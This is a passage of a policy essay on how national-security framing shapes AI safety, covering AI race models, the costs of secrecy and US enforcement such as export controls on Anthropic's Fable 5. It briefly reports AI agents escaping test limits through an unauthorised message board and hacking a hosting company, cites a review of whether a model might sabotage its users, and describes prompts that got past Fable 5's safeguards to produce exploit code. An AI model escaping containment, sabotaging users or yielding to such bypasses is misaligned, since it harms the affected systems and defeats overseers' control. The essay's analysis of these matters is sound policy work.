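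China's restraint may also be partly a result of American policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on high-end chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. If the chip controls keep China out of an AGI race, the lack of a race is poor evidence that the controls were unnecessary.

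The published plans could also be out of date or incomplete. The AI+ Initiative dates from 2025, before Mythos, and a secret military programme would not appear in it. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that Beijing has openly organised its economy around reaching AGI first. Chinese leaders might still decide to do so, and repeated American statements that AGI will settle the balance of power give them a reason to consider it.

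### What Beijing would have done anyway

China's drive to lead in AI began before most American officials had heard of AI safety. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and started Made in China 2025, a programme that aimed to replace foreign technology, in 2015. In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, which described AI as a new focus of international competition. American fears of losing an AI race date largely from that plan.

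The export controls then gave China a practical reason to keep developing its own chips. A company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips needs Chinese ones, whether American officials blocked the sale out of concern about missiles, runaway AI or market share. Changing the official reason for the controls while keeping them in place would not remove that need.

Where China's reaction is concerned, this is the best argument against the critics, and Beijing's similar complaints about routers and chips support it. Even so, Beijing can infer from the stated reason for a restriction what might end it. If Washington withholds chips because of a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, China could in principle offer safeguards in return. If the purpose is to keep America ahead, no safeguard would end the restriction, and self-reliance is the sensible response.

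The stated reason can also affect arguments inside China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the AI Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it is unusually direct evidence that American statements can weaken the people in China whom safety advocates most need. Because the remark was about dominance, a plan that called AI a danger to the American state without promising dominance might have caused them less trouble.

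## What race models say about fear of the rival

Economists and political scientists have used game theory to study how much fear of a rival weakens safety. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

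A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

National-security framing could enter the model by raising e. A speech that convinces leaders that a rival's victory would mean subjugation changes what they will risk to avoid losing, even though it gives neither country more chips or researchers.

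Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard reasons as follows:

1. To overtake, it must choose a safety level just below s − D.
2. If it does so, its AI works with probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard can expect s(1 − e).
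4. Overtaking therefore pays if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it sets its safety level s to D/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity doubles to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, although neither team's capability has changed. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

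Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but the enmity term e in their derivation is that of the team that is behind. If the United States is ahead, its safety level therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory. American speeches about the Chinese threat would then do harm mainly by frightening China.

The formula also gives some support to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, since a larger lead allows more safety. But if the policies that doubled a government's lead also doubled its rival's fear, the government would gain no safety.

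### Adding fear of the accident

In this model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory once e reaches 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its own race model and calls it unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

A small extension, which is illustrative and not from Armstrong and colleagues, removes the assumption by giving both teams a payoff of −k in a disaster. The laggard now expects (s − D) − k(1 − s + D) if it overtakes and s(1 − e) − k(1 − s) if it holds back. The expected loss k(1 − s) cancels out, but overtaking adds a further expected loss of kD because the laggard has to accept more risk than the leader did. The laggard does better by overtaking only if s > D(1 + k)/e, so the leader chooses s = min(1, D(1 + k)/e).

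Rescaling the payoffs gives the same answer. If a disaster is again worth 0 and a safe victory 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − e/(1 + k), which is the original model with enmity e/(1 + k).

| Lead (D) | Fear of the rival (e) | Added cost of disaster (k) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 20% |

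The effect of the framing therefore depends on which fear it raises more. If it doubles e, safety stays the same only if 1 + k also doubles. A warning that nobody could control superintelligence mostly raises k, and a warning that China will use AI to dominate the world mostly raises e. Safety advocates who combine the two warnings raise both, and the formula can't be used to predict which warning their audience will remember.

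### When fear of disaster makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes most of the prize, but a disaster would harm both states equally and is equally likely whichever of them deploys. The expected harm to a state is therefore the same whether it goes first or lets its rival go first, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each state deploys as soon as the advantage of going first covers its own costs of deploying, however terrible the disaster would be.

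This assumes that the rival would otherwise deploy at the same moment and with the same precautions, so holding back would not improve safety. In the extended Armstrong model, racing still reduces safety somewhat, because the laggard can win only by being less careful than the leader. Racing would also reduce safety in Tan's model if one state's restraint gave both states more time to work on safety.

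Tan also considers a state that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives itself a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival 80 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 units, going first is worth an extra 10 to the state, and doubling the loss doubles that extra value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The reasoning closely resembles the argument that America must win because China would be careless with superintelligence. A campaign that mainly increased fear of a Chinese accident could therefore speed up the race.

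### Close rivals, luck and information

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a race is decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Without luck, the formula for the leader's safety becomes min(1, D/e), as before. With luck, even the leader might lose, so its safety depends on its own fear of the rival as well as the laggard's fear.

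They find that greater enmity lowers safety or leaves it unchanged, whatever the states know about each other, and that expected safety rises or stays the same as the average damage from a disaster increases. Both results agree with the extended formula. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety is more likely to change who wins.

States that learn their capabilities are far apart have less reason to compete, but those that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. In one simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and more dangerous near the end.

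The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm that private information can do. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force, believing it was far behind, built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model, but it was chosen as an illustration, so it is not a test.

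*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait and learn more about a technology before using it. It finds that a close race isn't always the most dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it doesn't gamble, and the shared risk is lower while the gap remains.

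This complicates the case for keeping China behind through export controls. A lead of several months over a capable and frightened rival may produce the kind of laggard that Stafford and colleagues worry about. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from human players. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in an experiment risk much less than governments do, but their choices show that the behaviour also occurs outside mathematical models.

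Stafford and colleagues also show how investment in safety can increase the total risk. A state might use a modest version of a technology, with a 5 percent chance of disaster, because the most powerful version has a 30 percent chance. If researchers then halve the danger of the powerful version, the state may decide that 15 percent is acceptable and switch to it, which triples the risk. Hatz (2025) singles out this paradox in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

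The paradox is weaker under intense rivalry. States that fear each other enough already use the most dangerous version of a technology, so making it safer reduces the risk. Once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements also reduce the risk. The model therefore gives no general reason to stop funding safety research, least of all if the race is as fierce as critics of the national-security framing believe.

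### Whether both sides could hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when two states would both choose to slow down. Each state chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A state that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of being first.

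Accelerating against a cautious rival brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, and neither has a reason to abandon restraint if the other keeps to it.

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2, so restraint can last only if c, the harm from the shared danger, is greater than 2. Framing that doubles the perceived gap between winning and losing raises that threshold to 4. But even a very large c does not guarantee restraint, because a state that expects its rival to accelerate expects to suffer c whatever it does, so it accelerates too.

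Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same need for trust in a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. In their formulas, the outcome for evenly matched states that expect the winner to take everything and are fairly sure superintelligence is possible depends on how the harm from losing control compares with the value of a safe victory. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 8.9 times, both pause.

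If the states expect the loser to keep 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A pause therefore becomes possible at a lower fear of disaster when the states fear each other less. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the algebra. The 15 percent figure is harder to defend because it comes from surveys of experts who were guessing about a technology that did not exist.

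*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats the race as a problem of trust. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would greatly increase the risk of war, so states that care about survival should prefer to cooperate.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, examine trust more directly. They model two companies but suggest the results may apply to the United States and China. Each company would stop if its rival did, but suspects the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

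Framing could therefore do harm without changing e or k. An official who persuades Americans that China will never slow down, whatever America does, lowers their trust in this sense and makes stopping look pointless. But the official might be right, and a state that trusted such a rival would lose.

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let each company change its speed at any time. The companies race when the risk of disaster is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate risks, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

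### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single prize. But countries competing to spread AI through their economies can both do well, and Beijing's published plans suggest that economic adoption is much of what it wants. When the winner gains a smaller advantage, e is lower, so models built around one decisive victory probably exaggerate the danger of ordinary commercial competition.

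Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues also treat the race as a single choice of safety level, but real developers release a model, see what goes wrong and adjust. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated choices can make restraint easier to sustain if AGI isn't likely to arrive in the next round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime.

A model with one decision-maker per country also leaves out persuasion within that country. An American speech might raise Congress's fear of China without affecting the engineers who decide how long to test an AI model. It might also win a larger budget for AI, which Emery-Xu and colleagues rule out by fixing each state's resources in advance. Fear of the rival could then speed up development even if nobody cut safety testing.

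The basic models don't let the two sides negotiate a binding agreement, although rivals have sometimes done so. Armstrong and colleagues mention that trust might let teams agree on more safety than they would choose separately, but they do not model inspections or penalties. No one has measured e or k for the leaders of either country. Researchers could start by asking officials to rank an American victory, a Chinese victory and a disaster that harmed both countries, and then test whether describing AI differently changes their rankings.

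## What secrecy protects and what it costs

Officials who treat AI as a contest with an enemy have a reason to keep information from that enemy. But a government or company might withhold several kinds of information, and secrecy has different drawbacks for each.

| Information | Whom secrecy keeps out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Thieves, who could run the model without its safeguards | Outside researchers cannot examine the model's inner workings |
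| Dangerous knowledge, such as how to exploit a software flaw | Criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Defenders may not know what to fix |
| Test results | Competitors and rival states that want to know what a model can do | Outsiders cannot check a developer's claims about safety |
| Safety methods | Competitors who could use them to build better products | Models elsewhere, including in the rival country, stay less safe |
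| Incident reports | Attackers who might copy the incident, but also regulators and customers | Other developers may repeat the failure |

Fear of foreign attackers is a good reason to guard model weights and dangerous knowledge, but a much weaker reason to hide incident reports. An agency that routinely classifies information may not make that distinction.

### The case for secrecy

A developer can refuse dangerous requests only while it controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers and retrain it to comply, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The theft is therefore a safety failure whether the thief works for the Chinese government or a criminal gang. Publishing weaknesses in other systems can do similar harm, because attackers can exploit them at once while defenders may need years to replace those systems.

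Even the methods that testers use can be sensitive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that testers often use special techniques to get the best possible performance from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability would also help anyone trying to build a model with that ability, because it gives them a score to aim for.

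Giving outsiders access to confidential information creates more targets for attackers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one of them, attackers stole a key to publicly available models. That theft exposed little secret information, but an evaluator holding a company's unpublished research would be a more attractive target.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

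The best measurements of the harm secrecy does come from the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25 of those filed. These included applications on radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor who received an order could not obtain the patent or disclose the invention, had no right of appeal, and risked up to two years in prison for violating the order.

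Nearly all the remaining secrecy orders ended on 30 November 1945, so inventions filed early in the war usually stayed secret for much longer than those filed near the end. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this variation to measure the effects of secrecy. He compared secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and looked at whether the difference between them changed during the war. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would not have isolated the effect of secrecy, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. He excluded Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret after 1945.

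Gross's main measure was whether later patents cited the invention, which indicates that someone had done closely related work. Among companies without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials reviewed but did not make secret showed no such pattern, so secrecy was probably responsible. The difference came mostly from inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. He concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the ideas permanently.

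He found no effect on citations for all companies combined, or for the government's research contractors. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may be why they lost less. Companies that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. This effect was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts.

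Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The orders seem to have kept technology out of public view. Before 1945, new technical words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than new words from open patents. Use of the words from secret patents jumped once the orders ended. This is good evidence that the public didn't learn about the inventions, but it cannot show what German or Japanese intelligence knew.

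A classified AI programme might divide researchers in much the same way. Companies with security clearances could keep building on one another's work, while universities and small safety organisations would be left out. Secrecy could either intensify or ease the race. If it slows follow-on work, it slows both the development of dangerous capabilities and the research that would make them safer.

The wartime orders are also relevant to Leicht's warning that securitization is nearly impossible to reverse. Agencies could lift orders one at a time, but a 1945 account described a tendency to "play it safe" and leave them in force. In the records of one reviewing agency, Gross found only 311 early releases among 4,837 orders. Most of the rest stayed in force until the war ended, and in 1951 Congress gave the government permanent power to issue secrecy orders in peacetime. A long competition over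 AI has no obvious endpoint that would prompt a similar release.

### The unpublished discoveries about encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption.

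Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that there had been a new and valid discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He said questions about why the details were secret should go to the NSA.

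The case for withholding the details is strong. Naming an algorithm would show every capable attacker where to look, and changing encryption is slow. American agencies have until 2035 to finish the change, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. Many people can also follow the advice without knowing the reason. Whitehouse said anyone using reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the better protection anyway.

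Secrecy does more harm to organisations that have to decide which of many old systems to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, but did not say that any had been broken. Without more detail, independent cryptographers can't judge how serious the problem is or look for a cheaper remedy. The lack of detail also left room for confusion. The summary of Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, says that the government saw no immediate threat but the NSA disagreed, although the NSA had signed the statement that there was no immediate threat.

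Two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic had published different findings about encryption. Its researchers had used an internal model to study lattice cryptography, the basis of new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before releasing four papers. One described a new line of attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice-based systems.

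*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours before the release, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used older form of encryption. Once the papers were published, cryptographers could verify that the attack posed no immediate danger. The comparison is not entirely fair to the NSA, because Anthropic's attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so publishing it gave criminals nothing they could use. Agencies could still follow the procedure, showing a discovery to trusted outsiders first and publishing it once the owners of vulnerable systems have had time to replace them.

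National-security agencies kept these discoveries secret, but the national-security framing of AI safety probably did not cause the secrecy, because governments hid discoveries about codes long before anyone worried about AI. The secrecy could still add to Chinese mistrust. If the algorithms are in use around the world, Chinese banks and hospitals may depend on them, and Beijing, which already distrusts the NSA, may suspect it of exploiting the discoveries. There is no public evidence that the NSA is doing so, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to disprove.

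### Anthropic's redactions

Companies also keep safety evidence secret for their own reasons. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

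METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for making redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". No government had classified the material. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

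Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calls the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepts that its absence makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

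Byrne also thought the refusal strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. But if the redacted pages describe ways to make AI research faster, publishing them could speed up every developer, which someone worried about a race would want to avoid. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more.

Earlier reviews show why outside access to the evidence matters. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97-fold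 speed-up.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic used a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly designed questions.

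A company can let a reviewer read a full report but publish only part of it. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the people using it, and commented publicly on both the argument and the redactions. This kind of review gives readers some protection against a company that hides inconvenient evidence, but they have to trust the reviewer, who depends on the company for access.

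Ordinary competition was enough to produce the redactions, so they are evidence against blaming secrecy mainly on national-security language. But a security classification would be harder to undo. Anthropic can still decide to send Byrne the report, whereas it could not release classified findings on its own, including any from the classified testing that a 2026 executive order provides for.

### Safety work that rivals could share

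Secrecy about safety has an unusual drawback in a race, because an accident in the rival's country could also harm your own. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the British government what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. A Chinese developer testing similar agents would benefit from knowing how the OpenAI agents escaped, and so would everyone whose computers the developer's agents might reach.

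Bucknall and colleagues set out four ways working with a rival on safety could backfire. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assessed four kinds of safety work against these risks, and judged that verification research and the writing of common protocols would be easier to share than infrastructure or model testing.

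Verification means confirming a claim a developer or government has made. For example, two countries might jointly develop a way to prove how much compute a training run used. The work would be unlikely to improve anyone's AI, and both countries would have more reason to trust a tool they had built together. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and one country might secretly design the tool so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

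Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about it, without sharing the details of every failure. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret, as countries already do with international standards for cryptographic equipment. Both would benefit if weights were harder for terrorists to steal, but each might be reluctant to help the other defend against its own spies.

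Shared computing clusters are riskier because they can train dangerous models as well as test safe ones. Joint tests of hacking ability could expose weaknesses in each country's infrastructure. But some work in these areas is fairly harmless, such as general software for running tests or tests of whether a model produces false or biased content.

These ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but don't weigh them against its benefits. The safety work that is easiest to share may not be what prevents the worst accidents. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful. A government that gave such a method to a rival would reduce the chance of an accident but also improve the rival's products.

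The framing could affect whether an official shares a safety method with China, even if the facts stayed the same. An official who mainly fears a Chinese accident might share the method to prevent one, even if doing so helped China make some progress, much as American officials shared nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union. An official who mainly fears a Chinese victory would probably keep it secret.

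Some sharing already happens without any decision by governments. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. Their published papers give developers in both countries access to the same methods. A secrecy rule broad enough to cover university safety research would end that access.

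## What national-security agencies can enforce

Defenders of the national-security framing can argue that safety rules need an enforcer, even if they accept that secrecy has drawbacks. Once one developer ignores a voluntary standard, competition gives the others a reason to do the same. To enforce a standard, a government needs legal power over companies, intelligence about foreign spies and weapons programmes, the skill to test models for weapons-related abilities, and some ability to act abroad. America's national-security agencies together have all four, but no civilian AI regulator in the country does.

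Weapons testing would be the hardest part for outsiders to take over. To judge whether a model has given good advice on designing a nuclear warhead, a tester must know the right answer, and American law restricts that knowledge to people with a security clearance. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign service is trying to steal a model's weights. Ordinary regulators often act after a product has hurt people, which would be too late for stolen weights because nobody can recall them.

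The term "national-security agencies" is loose. The NSA clearly is one, but CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, are part of the civilian Commerce Department. BIS matters to the argument because it uses national-security law.

### Compulsory reports, 2023 to 2025

The government first tried to compel frontier developers through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. In October 2023, President Biden used it to order developers to report on their largest training runs, their safety tests and their protection of model weights. The order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, several times what outsiders estimated any model of the time had used. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. According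 to the Cairo Review, the order's lasting effect was to make government scrutiny of private AI development normal.

Under this order, officials could learn of a dangerous test result but could not stop the model's release. The penalties were also light, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for wilfully withholding information under the Act. BIS proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them.

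On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) notes. The order's basis in national-security law did not protect it. An act of Congress would have been harder to repeal, whether its purpose was defence or consumer protection.

### Tests by agreement

CAISI examines models more closely than the 2023 order required, but only with the developer's consent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes one such arrangement, in which CAISI and its British counterpart tested several versions of the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. They found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the system. This is good evidence that government testing can make a model safer. But a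 company can withdraw from such an agreement, and CAISI cannot block a model that fails.

Under Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and officials help to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. It also limits the classified tests to cyber capabilities, so it does not provide for testing whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a pathogen.

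According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the 2023 and 2026 orders both aim to let officials see powerful models before the public does. The main difference is that this early access was mandatory under Biden's order and is voluntary under Trump's.

An earlier, more demanding draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing ceremony planned for 21 May, explaining that America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The China argument helped to weaken a safety measure that national-security agencies would have run, though companies' commercial reasons for wanting a shorter wait may also have contributed.

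### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the order and before officials had designed the voluntary framework. Both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

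Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, raised the alarm after its researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026). Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then called Dario Amodei.

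The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises unnamed officials' account of those calls. The officials had asked the NSA to look at Amazon's findings, thought they had "proof", and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting access to two of its models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives the letter's legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could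 not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

A safety rule enforced through export law sorts users by nationality, even when the danger doesn't depend on nationality. The letter barred a hospital in Britain from using Fable 5 but did not bar an American criminal. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the case for the restriction. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, and warned that applying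 the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

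Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the concern with the company. The Cairo Review considers this fear unlikely to have been the main reason.

Later tests gave Anthropic's technical argument some support. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, almost everything the controls denied foreigners was available from China. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result.

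Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let a group of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

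In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW's account of a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help with their tests, and computing power for government research.

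On enforcement power, the episode supports the defenders' case. Within hours of receiving a letter, a company switched off a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use, and less than three weeks later it had agreed to closer supervision. No state or federal AI regulator had done anything comparable.

The decision to shut the model down is weaker evidence of good judgement. The warning came from a private company, not from secret intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But if Anthropic is right about CAISI's view of the original safeguards, the government's own testers gave little support for the shutdown.

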